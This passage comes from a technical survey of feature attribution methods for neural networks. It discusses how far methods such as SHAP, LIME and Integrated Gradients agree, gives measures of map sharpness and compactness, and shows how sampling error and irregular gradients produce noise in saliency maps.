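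The chance levels for two of these datasets differ widely.

| Measure | Chance level | COMPAS ($k=5$, $d=7$) | News ($k=11$, $d=44$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | $k/d$ | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Sign agreement | $k/2d$ | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Rank agreement | $1/d$ | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Signed rank agreement | $1/2d$ | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

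On COMPAS, the methods scored somewhat higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other measures. These two measures also have the highest chance levels. Feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three. Rank agreement was lower on German Credit than on COMPAS, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that German Credit's larger number of features may be the reason. Having more features lowers the rank agreement expected by chance from 0.14 to 0.05.

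On the news texts, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which is poor, though possibly still several times the chance level. The feature agreement between plain gradients and Gradient×Input was 0.61, which falls to about 0.48 after correction for chance. The corrected figure is still slightly too high, because short texts have a higher chance level than the average text.

The highest and lowest agreement both occurred on photographs. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored predefined image segments, reached a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. The two pairs differ in both their methods and the size of the image parts they scored, so the results do not show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

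### Choosing k for each input

Krishna and colleagues set $k$ to 11, a quarter of the average length, for every news text. In a text of 11 words, any two methods would agree perfectly. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) criticise fixed values for this reason in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*. They also object that if three words have high scores and the rest score near zero, $k = 5$ adds two almost arbitrary words to the comparison.

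Kamp and colleagues instead select peaks, which are words that score higher than both neighbouring words and above the average for the text. The number of selected words therefore varies with the text and the method. They tested six methods on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The inputs had 21 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average. SHAP maps had 4.5 peaks on average and Integrated Gradients maps had 7.3, while human annotators highlighted four words.

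They measured agreement by taking every word that at least one method selected and averaging the share of methods that selected it. With two methods that select $k$ words each and share $o$ of them, this gives

$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{k}{2k - o}$$

so two methods with no words in common still score 0.5. At a fixed $k$, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input agreed least with the other methods. Selecting peaks raised agreement most for these two, and the gain depended on the fixed value used for comparison. For Gradient×Input it was 0.10 over $k = 1$ but only 0.02 over $k = 4$, and neither method gained anything over values above 5.

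For Integrated Gradients, the peak rule's gain over $k = 4$ was 0.01. Chance could explain this, because selecting more words raises the expected overlap. For two unrelated maps of 21 tokens, the expected score is about 0.56 when each selects four, and about 0.58 when one selects seven and the other four or five. The peak rule avoids arbitrary cut-offs, but a study that uses it should compute the chance level from the number of words each method selected.

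### Why methods disagree

Many disagreements arise because the methods estimate different quantities. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that this explains more of the disagreement than differences in quality do. They trained a network on data from a known rule,

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, $X_1$ has a mean of 0 and $X_2$ has a mean of 2. For a case with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2$, a network that had learned the rule perfectly would produce these scores:

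| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient×Input | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, average case as baseline | 1 | 0 |

The two features tie in the first row, $X_2$ leads in the next two, and $X_1$ leads in the last. All four rows are correct. The last two use the same method with different baselines, so changing the baseline alone can reverse a ranking. The same division appears in the COMPAS results, where plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

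Methods that remove features can disagree for two further reasons, which Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, analyse with the model

$$F(x) = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$$

Here $x_1$ has a mean of 0, $x_2$ is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_4$ tends to be higher when $x_3$ is. The first reason is the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$. A method that measures $x_1$ on its own averages over both values of $x_2$ and gives $x_1$ a score of 0. A method that removes $x_1$ from the complete input gives $x_1$ the whole interaction, $3x_1x_2$. A Shapley value splits the interaction equally, so $x_1$ gets $1.5x_1x_2$.

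The second reason methods disagree is that features can be dependent, and value functions handle that dependence differently. The interventional value function gives $x_4$ on its own a score of $2x_4$, while the conditional one also credits $x_4$ for the information it carries about $x_3$. Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two methods remove features in the same way, the gap between their scores is a weighted sum of interactions. When the methods differ only in how they treat dependence, the gap comes entirely from the difference between the distributions they use to fill in missing features.

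GRANITE uses this result to reduce disagreement by dividing the data into regions. In the example, $x_1$ has the effect $3x_1$ wherever $x_2 = 1$ and $-3x_1$ wherever $x_2 = -1$, so all three methods agree within each region. The procedure builds a decision tree, choosing each split to reduce disagreement as much as possible. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on hourly bicycle rentals with three types of model. Three levels of splits left 3 to 4 per cent of the local disagreement due to interactions and 11 to 16 per cent of that due to dependence. One tree separated working days, when rentals peak in the rush hours, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. Effects that change smoothly may require many regions. The experiments used only tabular data, and the analysis does not cover plain gradients, because they do not remove features.

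Sampling error also causes disagreement between methods. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, ran each sampling method ten times on the same input and model. For Kernel SHAP on news texts, the average distance between two runs was in the tens of thousands or higher with up to 100 samples, and below 1 with 300. The software library they used takes 25 samples by default. The number of samples or steps needed also varied up to 12-fold between networks that differed only in their initial weights.

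Random error in a method's scores limits how well it can agree with another method. If the scores have a correlation of 0.64 with those from a rerun, and the errors in the two runs are independent, the method's expected correlation with an error-free method is at most $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$, even if both estimate the same quantity. A comparison should therefore report each method's agreement with its own reruns alongside its agreement with other methods.

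### An impossibility theorem

When methods disagree, choosing one that satisfies formal axioms, such as Integrated Gradients or SHAP, does not guarantee a correct answer to the common question of how the output responds to a small change in one feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. A loan applicant might ask such a question to learn whether a higher credit score would help, and a developer might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

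The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. Linear means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question.
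2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Suppose the user wants to distinguish two behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the attribution scores alone. Let $\text{Spec}$ be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and $\text{Sens}$ the lowest over all models with the second. Then

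$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1$$

A coin flip already achieves 1, so in the worst case no rule for reading the scores does better than guessing.

The proof can be illustrated with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The model $f(x) = x/2$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. A second model rises from 0 to 1.5 at $x = 1.5$, then falls to 1 at $x = 2$. Completeness requires Integrated Gradients and SHAP to give the feature a score of 1 in both models, so the two methods agree exactly. But that score doesn't show whether increasing $x$ from 2 will raise the output, as in the first model, or lower it, as in the second. Plain gradients show the direction if the change is small enough.

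The theorem rules out a guarantee over all models in the class, but it does not show that the scores are misleading for any particular model, and they are reliable for linear ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on eight datasets, changing one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing on both kinds of question. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by running the model on many altered inputs.

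*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result for much simpler functions, where a single group of correlated features is enough to make scores for individual features fail. It also proves that scores for groups of features can succeed in such cases.

### Disagreement between equally accurate models

So far the model has stayed the same while the method changed. Maps can also differ because two models solve the same task in different ways. The existence of many equally accurate models with different solutions is known as the Rashomon effect. Müller and colleagues separate the two kinds of disagreement with one formula:

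$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta\big(\phi(f, x^{(i)}),\ \psi(g, x^{(i)})\big)$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are models, $\phi$ and $\psi$ are attribution methods, $\delta$ is a measure of how much two maps differ, and $x^{(1)}, \ldots, x^{(n)}$ are the inputs for which both models predict the same class.

| Models | Methods | What the formula measures |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same, run twice | Sampling error |
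| Same | Different | Disagreement between methods |
| Different | Same | Disagreement between models |

Müller and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news texts, varying only the initial weights within each dataset. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best. These networks made nearly indistinguishable predictions, with an average distance between two networks' output probabilities of between 0.002 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet in most cases the maps from a single method varied widely between networks, especially when judged by their top features.

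Attribution maps that differ between two networks can both be correct. If two features always have the same value, one network can rely on the first and another on the second, and both will make identical predictions. Correct maps of the two networks must then differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A company that replaces a model with an equally accurate one should therefore expect the explanations to change.

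Müller and colleagues also asked whether the same pairs of methods disagree on every network. They ranked the ten pairs by agreement on each network, then compared the rankings between networks. When agreement was measured by top features, the average correlation between rankings was 0.63 to 0.67, depending on the dataset. These averages leave out correlations that were not statistically significant. With only ten pairs to rank, this removes roughly everything between −0.5 and 0.5, so the averages probably make the rankings look more consistent than they were. A result from one network is therefore weak evidence about which methods generally agree.

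### From agreement to correctness

When methods disagree, trusting what most of them have in common works only if they make independent errors, and many do not. Koenen and Wright point out that the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same scores as Gradient×Input on ReLU networks, so agreement between these two methods is not extra evidence that the scores are correct.

Different calculations can also share a flaw. In the first section's example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the plain gradient and Gradient×Input are both zero at $x = 2$. SmoothGrad is also zero, except when a rare sample lands below $x = 1$. All three methods agree that $x$ contributed nothing. A vote between these three and Integrated Gradients would reject the Integrated Gradients score, which is the only one that accounts for the change in output.

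People have no reliable alternative to voting. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting COMPAS explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky when the goal is to find out whether the model does something unexpected. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven resolved them by personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and two used a measure such as faithfulness.

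Changing the model can also raise agreement. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks with an added penalty for low correlation between plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. On housing data, the pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87 to 96 per cent. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not include, rose from 56 to 79 per cent, or from 0.12 to 0.58 after correction for chance. On electricity price data, this training reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

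The methods' definitions of contribution did not change, but the training produced networks on which they led to more similar rankings. These networks were also closer to linear, although Schwarzschild and colleagues found that making networks more linear in another way barely improved agreement.

They added random features to the data to check whether the penalty had made the maps uninformative. On the electricity data, LIME put a random feature among its top five for 11.8 per cent of inputs after ordinary training and 9.1 per cent after consensus training, compared with more than 98 per cent expected by chance. The maps therefore still separated useful features from useless ones. However, consensus training had changed how the maps ranked the useful features, and the test does not show whether that ranking was correct. Once a model has been trained to make attribution methods agree, their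 agreement is no longer independent evidence about its maps.

When two methods estimate the same quantity by different calculations, close agreement is evidence against coding mistakes and sampling error. Exact Shapley values are a good check on any estimate, and Krishna and colleagues could calculate them for COMPAS because its seven features have only 128 subsets.

When two methods define contribution differently, agreement shows that the choice between them makes little difference for that input. According to Herbinger and colleagues' result, agreement can also indicate that a feature interacts little with others, although interactions with opposite signs may cancel out. A developer who finds that the snow ranks highest in the Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Grad-CAM maps can report that this finding does not depend on the choice among the three. To establish that the classifier relies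 on the snow, the developer has to change the snow and run the classifier again.

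## Measuring sharpness and peak focus

Unlike agreement, sharpness can be measured on a single map. Its two parts are concentration, which depends only on the sizes of the scores, and compactness, which also depends on where the cells are.

### Four measures of concentration

Let a map have $d$ cells with non-negative scores $s_1, \ldots, s_d$, and let $p_i = s_i / \sum_j s_j$ be the share of the total that cell $i$ holds. The most common measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, compute it from the absolute values of the scores. With the shares sorted from the smallest, $p_{(1)}$, to the largest, $p_{(d)}$, it is

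$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_{(k)}\,\frac{d - k + 0.5}{d}$$

Normalised entropy measures how evenly the total is spread over the cells:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i$$

where cells with a share of zero add nothing. The third measure is the smallest fraction of cells that together hold half the total score. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, use it to compare maps of video classifiers. The fourth is the ratio of the highest score to the mean score:

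$$R = \frac{\max_i s_i}{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i s_i} = d \times p_{(d)}$$

A concentrated map has a high $G$ and $R$, but a low $H$ and a low half-score fraction.

The ratio $R$ and the half-score fraction measure peak focus. $R$ is the highest cell's share of the total multiplied by the number of cells. The half-score fraction counts how many of the highest cells are needed to reach half of the total. The Gini index and the entropy depend on how the total is divided among all the cells, including the low ones.

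Toy map A from the first section has the value 4 in four of its 16 cells and 0 in the rest. Each high cell holds 0.25 of the total, and the four fractions in the Gini formula add up to $(3.5 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5)/16 = 0.5$, so $G = 1 - 2 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. The normalised entropy is $\ln 4 / \ln 16 = 0.5$. Map B has the same values in different places, and map C has the value 1 everywhere. A fourth map, D, has the value 5 in one cell and 1 in the other 15.

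| Measure | A and B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.75 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Half-score fraction | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Maximum-to-mean ratio | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Map D is nearly flat apart from one spike, yet its maximum-to-mean ratio equals that of map A. This ratio alone doesn't distinguish the two maps, so a study should also report a measure that uses every cell.

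Random scores measure as somewhat sharper than a completely flat map. On a large map with scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the Gini index is about 0.33, the half-score fraction is 0.29 and the maximum-to-mean ratio is just under 2. The normalised entropy is about 0.95 on a 7×7 grid and 0.98 on a 224×224 image, close to the value of 1 for a flat map. A Gini index of 0.35 is therefore barely above what random scores produce, although it may look like moderate concentration.

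### Compactness

Maps A and B have the same values in every row of the table because none of the four formulas uses a cell's position. Randomly shuffling a map's pixels would leave all four numbers unchanged, so compactness needs a separate measure.

In March 2026, Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, proposed one called Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness, or MST-C. It has five steps:

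1. Take absolute values and keep the fifth of the pixels with the highest scores.
2. Link each kept pixel to its 500 nearest kept neighbours, and record the length of each link.
3. Find the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the kept pixels without forming a loop. Call its length $L$.
4. Find the area $A$ of the convex hull, the shape that a rubber band stretched around the kept pixels would enclose.
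5. Combine the two quantities, where $n$ is the number of kept pixels and $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the image:

$$\text{MST-C} = \sqrt{h^2 + w^2} \times \frac{n}{L} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{A}}$$

The factor $n/L$ is high when the kept pixels lie next to one another, and $1/\sqrt{A}$ is high when all of them lie in a small part of the image. The first factor, the image diagonal, only rescales the result.

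In map A, the four high cells form a block, so the tree has a length of 3 and the hull has an area of 1, measured between the centres of the cells. The score is $5.66 \times 4/3 \times 1 = 7.5$. In map B, the tree has a length of 6 and the hull has an area of 4, so the score is $5.66 \times 4/6 \times 1/2 = 1.9$. The two maps get different MST-C scores, but the same score on each of the four concentration measures. MST-C cannot replace those measures. If a program keeps all 16 tied cells of map C, that map gets an MST-C score of 2.0, slightly more than B, although its cells' scores are not concentrated at all.

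Mesgari and colleagues applied the measure to 250 photographs and three networks. Two of the networks were ordinary classifiers, and the third, SimCLR, was trained on unlabeled images. They ran LRP with three sets of rules.

| Method | ResNet-34 | VGG-16 | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 265 | 198 | not run |
| LRP with ε, z⁺ and flat rules | 145 | 140 | 136 |
| LRP with ε, γ and zᴮ rules | 131 | 135 | 130 |
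| LRP with the ε rule only | 131 | 119 | 120 |
| SHAP (gradient version) | 116 | 118 | 122 |
| Integrated Gradients | 116 | 118 | 119 |

These scores are about 100 times what the formula gives, so they are useful only for comparison with one another. The reported hull sizes make sense only as square roots of areas. On that reading, the hull around an Integrated Gradients map on ResNet-34 had the area of a square 220 pixels wide, in a photograph 224 pixels wide, and the hull around a Grad-CAM map had the area of a square 124 pixels wide. The average link in the tree differed less, at about 1.24 pixels for Integrated Gradients and 1.00 for Grad-CAM. Most of Grad-CAM's lead on this network therefore came from the hull, which a few stray pixels near the corners can stretch over the whole image.

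In the table, LRP with only the ε rule scored higher on ResNet-34 than on the other two networks, but that score is partly an artefact. Mesgari and colleagues say the network's shortcut connections broke the map into isolated clusters, which inflated the score.

MST-C overlaps with the concentration measures. Its correlation with the Gini index reached 0.85 for one method on SimCLR. To show that MST-C adds information, Mesgari and colleagues compare two maps with MST-C scores of 161 and 125 but nearly equal "effective complexity", a count of the pixels that matter. The counts were 50,172 and 50,176 out of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 image. Counts this close to the maximum could hardly have distinguished any two maps. Maps A and B show more clearly what MST-C adds.

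Trędowicz and colleagues used a simpler measure, contiguity, in October 2026. They select the highest-scoring sixteenth of the cells and report the fraction with at least one selected neighbour. The VideoMamba classifiers in their study divide each frame of a clip into patches and read the patches in sequence while updating a fixed-size internal state. READ is a new attribution method for such classifiers, and MambaLRP adapts LRP to them. Layer-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM. The table gives the results on Kinetics-400, a collection of clips of human actions.

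| Map | Half-score fraction (lower is more concentrated) | Contiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed centre (control) | 0.364 | 1.00 |
| Random (control) | 0.293 | 0.21 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.173 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.122 | 0.45 |
| MambaLRP | 0.086 | 0.81 |
| READ | 0.028 | 0.86 |

The fixed central spot had a perfect contiguity of 1.00 on all three datasets without using the model or the clip, so high contiguity alone is not evidence that a map depends on either. It was also the least concentrated map in the table, even less concentrated than random scores. Integrated Gradients and Layer-CAM reverse their order between the columns, a difference that would be lost in a single sharpness score.

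Unlike MST-C, contiguity can fail to detect that the high cells are scattered. A map whose high cells form many separate pairs across the picture also scores 1.00 on contiguity, because every selected cell has a selected neighbour.

### Changing sharpness without changing the evidence

Post-processing choices affect these measures as much as they affect agreement. Shrinking map A to 2×2 by averaging lowers its Gini index from 0.75 to 0. Enlarging map A to 8×8 by copying each cell into a 2×2 block adds no information, but it raises the normalised entropy from 0.5 to 0.67 and leaves the other three measures unchanged. The highest possible maximum-to-mean ratio is the number of cells, so it is 49 on a 7×7 grid and 50,176 on a 224×224 image. Entropies and ratios from different resolutions are therefore not comparable.

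Mesgari and colleagues resized maps to between 16×16 and 512×512 and found that smooth enlargement made the coarser methods' maps less compact as the resolution rose. The gaps between methods narrowed, but their order barely changed.

Capping can have a large effect. Suppose one cell has a score of 85 and the other 15 each have a score of 1. The Gini index is 0.79 and the maximum-to-mean ratio is 13.6. Capping the scores at 5 turns this map into map D, with a Gini index of 0.19 and a ratio of 4, although the model and its output are unchanged.

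The treatment of negative scores matters just as much. For a large map of pure noise, with scores drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, taking absolute values gives a Gini index of 0.41. Setting the negative scores to zero instead gives 0.71, because half of the cells are then zero. If one method's maps were treated the first way and another's the second way, the second method would look much sharper, even if both produced only noise.

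A method can also get a higher compactness score by ignoring part of the network. The flat rule in LRP spreads each score evenly over the inputs that fed into it, regardless of the learned weights. Mesgari and colleagues normally apply this rule only to the first layer, but in one experiment they extended it to progressively more of the early layers. MST-C rose until the rule covered ten layers, where it reached 308, higher than for any Grad-CAM map in their resizing experiment. Judging by eye, however, they thought the maps looked best when the rule covered about one layer. They conclude that MST-C seems biased towards blobs.

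Post-processing also contributes much to READ's position at the top of the concentration table. The method keeps only the 96 channels with the largest weights in each block of the network, and it scales down cells where positive and negative contributions cancel. Trędowicz and colleagues write that these two steps make the maps sparse. They also tested a milder version of the scaling in an ablation on two datasets. It made the maps more faithful when they replaced removed patches with the average of the clip, but the results were mixed when they cut the patches out of the sequence instead.

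### When the model uses many cells

High concentration is desirable only if the model relies on few cells. If a model adds up 16 pixels and every pixel in the image has the value 1, each pixel contributes exactly 1 relative to a black baseline. The correct map is then map C, which has a Gini index of 0, and any map with a higher index is wrong. More realistic examples are a classifier that detects fog from the overall haziness of a photograph and one that recognises a lung disease from a faint change across the whole X-ray.

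*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a loan model. If the model uses only one of its 100 inputs, a single score explains it completely. If the output depends on every combination of the 100 inputs, a faithful explanation has to include all of them, and a shorter list omits things that affected the decision. LIME usually lists at most ten parts, so it makes the same kind of omission for any model that relies on more than ten.

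Attribution maps can also be most concentrated at one level of pruning and most faithful at another. Suwal and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, then pruned it by removing the smallest weights and retraining the rest. The Integrated Gradients maps were most concentrated with about 20 per cent of the weights removed, but they were no more faithful than before pruning. Faithfulness improved only beyond 30 per cent and was highest at 50 to 70 per cent, where the example maps looked noisier again. The experiment used one architecture and one small dataset, so these percentages may not hold for others.

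### Clarity

Researchers often assume that sharper maps are easier for people to read correctly. Mesgari and colleagues present MST-C as a measure of how legible people find a map, but they have not yet checked this claim with a user study. They describe legibility as a precursor of understanding.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, did test people, though on a different question. They showed 90 participants Grad-CAM maps of ImageNet photographs. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw nine renderings of the same map with different display settings and selected every one that captured the object well. A third of the participants saw binary masks, a third saw contour lines and a third saw heatmaps.

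Participants approved more often of maps with lower entropy when they saw them as masks or contours. Zhao and colleagues measured the entropy of the score levels, which is low when a map contains only a few distinct values, so this result is not clear evidence for concentration. Map C has a single value, so its entropy is the lowest possible under this definition but the highest possible under the earlier one. The layout of the trials may also explain part of the result, because a map with only two values looks much the same at most thresholds, and a participant who approves of one rendering will tend to approve of the others.

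On average, participants approved 3.6 of the nine renderings when the map spilled over the edges of the object and 2.4 when it covered only part of the object. As the overlap between map and object grew, approval rose about twice as fast for contours and heatmaps as for masks. Approval therefore depends on both the map and how it is displayed, so a comparison of methods should display all maps in the same way.

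The main limitation is that the task did not depend on what the model had used, so a correct map of the wolf classifier would have failed it. The results show how well a map seems to fit an object, not whether people understand the model.

Nofshin and colleagues gave participants questions with correct answers about how to treat imaginary aliens. Participants used a list of scores for how much each trait affected the outcome. One group received scores that were as faithful as possible. A second received sparse scores, many of which were zero, and a third received robust scores, which stayed the same for similar aliens. The fourth received scores that were both sparse and robust. Each participant studied ten solved cases and then answered 30 questions.

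| Task | Question | Result for all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden feature | Did the doctor use a particular trait? | Faithful scores beat the other three types |
| What-if | Would the risk rise or fall if one measurement changed? | Robust scores beat sparse ones |
| Prediction | Is this alien healthy or sick? | Faithful scores beat sparse-and-robust ones; sparse scores had no significant advantage |
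| Prediction under time pressure | The same question, with a clock | No significant differences |

Concentration was a disadvantage in the first task because the forbidden trait often had a small effect, with a score such as 0.05, and a list that keeps only the largest scores shows it as zero. A developer checking whether a classifier uses the background has the same problem if the background's influence is weak.

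Sparse scores were most likely to help in the prediction task, because multiplying and adding many numbers is tiring. The model in that task also relied on few traits at a time, so making the scores sparse did not reduce their faithfulness. In simulations with artificial users, sparse scores did better under time pressure. The paper's text reports the same result for people ($p < 0.01$), but its table shows no significant difference between sparse and faithful scores across all participants.

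The groups had a median of ten people, so the study could easily have missed moderate effects. Of 17 differences the simulations had predicted, seven appeared among all participants and 13 among the better-performing half. The second figure is weaker evidence because Nofshin and colleagues chose that half by its scores on the same questions. The explanations were also short lists of named traits, and reading them may take a different skill from reading a heatmap over thousands of pixels.

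To test clarity in the hypothetical study specified earlier, researchers would build some classifiers that rely on the background and some that don't. Developers would see maps from one method and judge whether each classifier relies on the background. Their accuracy and the time they take would measure clarity for that decision, and a group that saw only control maps would show how much they could have guessed.

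## Measuring noise and stability

The concentration measures cannot detect speckle because they don't depend on where the cells are, and the compactness measures use only the highest cells. Measuring noise requires comparing every cell with its neighbours. The resulting score is still ambiguous, because speckle has several causes and counts as noise only if it doesn't correspond to anything the model uses.

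### Where speckle comes from

One cause is irregular gradients. The function $f(x) = x + \frac{1}{50}\sin(50x)$ stays within 0.02 of the line $y = x$, but its gradient, $1 + \cos(50x)$, can fall from 2 to 0 when $x$ changes by about 0.06. If a network's output has ripples like these in thousands of pixels, neighbouring pixels can get very different scores in a plain-gradient map. Each score is correct for a tiny change to its pixel but can be badly wrong for a change of 0.5. The average slope of $f$ over that distance, for example, is always between 0.92 and 1.08, even where its gradient is 0 or 2.

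Ordinary training does little to prevent such ripples because its objectives do not regularise the gradients with respect to the input, as Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) note in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. They also cite earlier work on "gradient shattering", which found that gradients come to resemble white noise as networks get deeper. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, infer from the gradient shattering work that a speckled map may reflect the model rather than a failure of the method.

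Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive how far a gradient map can move for a network with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$. The gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$, so for two nearby inputs $x$ and $x'$

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sup |H''| \times \|w\|^2 \times \|x' - x\|$$

Here $H''$ is the curvature of $H$, or how quickly its slope changes. In the rippled example the curvature reaches 50, so moving $x$ by 0.01 can change the gradient by almost 0.5. The bound does not apply directly to deep networks, but it shows why a model's maps can be unstable even when its predictions are stable.

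Sampling error also produces speckle. When methods such as LIME and SmoothGrad use too few samples, their error varies from cell to cell. If the samples are independent, quadrupling their number halves the typical error.

Some speckle is detail that the model uses. A classifier that recognises a fabric by its weave depends on a fine alternation of light and dark, so a faithful attribution map may have to alternate too. This would worsen the method's noise score.

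### Separating the causes

Running a method twice with different seeds shows how much of the speckle is sampling error. Let $T$ be the map the method would produce with unlimited samples, and let the two runs give $M_1 = T + e_1$ and $M_2 = T + e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent errors. Then $T$ cancels in $(M_1 - M_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and the variance of this quantity equals the error variance of a single run.

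Suppose a noise estimator gives 0.010 for each run and 0.006 for this scaled difference. About 60 per cent of the speckle is then sampling error, and doubling the number of samples should halve that part to 0.003. The other 0.004 will remain however many samples the method takes. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM use no random sampling, so none of their speckle is sampling error. Integrated Gradients uses none either, but it can have an approximation error, which more steps along the path will reduce.

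In SmoothGrad, using more samples reduces the sampling error, while adding more noise to the image smooths the function itself. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, the ripple in the example's gradient shrinks to about 4 per cent of its original size. The resulting map is cleaner, but it describes a smoothed version of the network.

One can separate the network's contribution to the noise from the method's by running the same method on an ordinary network and on an adversarially trained one with the same architecture. Adversarial training looks for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image. If the speckle largely disappears on the adversarially trained network, the ordinary network's gradients probably caused it.

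Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared adversarially trained networks with ordinarily trained ones, using nine attribution methods and five architectures. Maps from the three gradient-based methods were less noisy on the adversarially trained networks and localised objects significantly better. For Grad-CAM, its predecessor CAM and the perturbation methods, localisation did not differ significantly between the two kinds of network. None of these methods uses the gradient at a pixel as that pixel's score, so the results are consistent with irregular gradients causing much of the noise.

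Adversarial training also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76 to 56 per cent and its average confidence from 0.89 to 0.56. A variant trained on both real and altered images kept the accuracy at 77 per cent, which would make it a better-matched comparison, but Nourelahi and colleagues found its maps no better than those of the purely adversarially trained network.

Bhusal and colleagues trained networks both normally and adversarially on three small image datasets. The table shows how adversarial training changed their accuracy and plain-gradient maps.

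| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Gini index | Relative output stability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (clothing) | 89.9 → 79.9 | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 90.9 → 80.5 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 96.3 → 70.8 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 |

With adversarial training, the maps became more concentrated and changed less when noise was added to the image without changing the prediction. But relative output stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, got worse on all three datasets. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as maps that fluctuate while the output barely moves. Another possible reason is that adversarial training makes the logits change less, which shrinks the denominator, so the ratio can rise even if the maps are steadier.

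Adding a blurring layer early in the adversarially trained network partly restored relative output stability and made the maps even steadier under noise. In a study with 65 graduate students, the average agreement with "I trust the model's classification" rose from 2.02 out of 5 for the ordinary network to 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with the blurring layer. The students thus put more trust in the networks with cleaner maps, even though those networks were about ten percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one on FMNIST and CIFAR-10, the datasets used in the study.

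Comparing an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one cannot show whether the ordinary network uses the specks, because the two may have learned to rely on different features. A developer has to change the speckled pixels and rerun the ordinary network to find out.

### Two noise estimators

Myana and colleagues took two estimators from image processing and applied them to attribution maps. One slides a 3×3 filter over the map:

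$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 4 & -2 \\ 1 & -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{36\,n} \sum_{c} R_c^2$$

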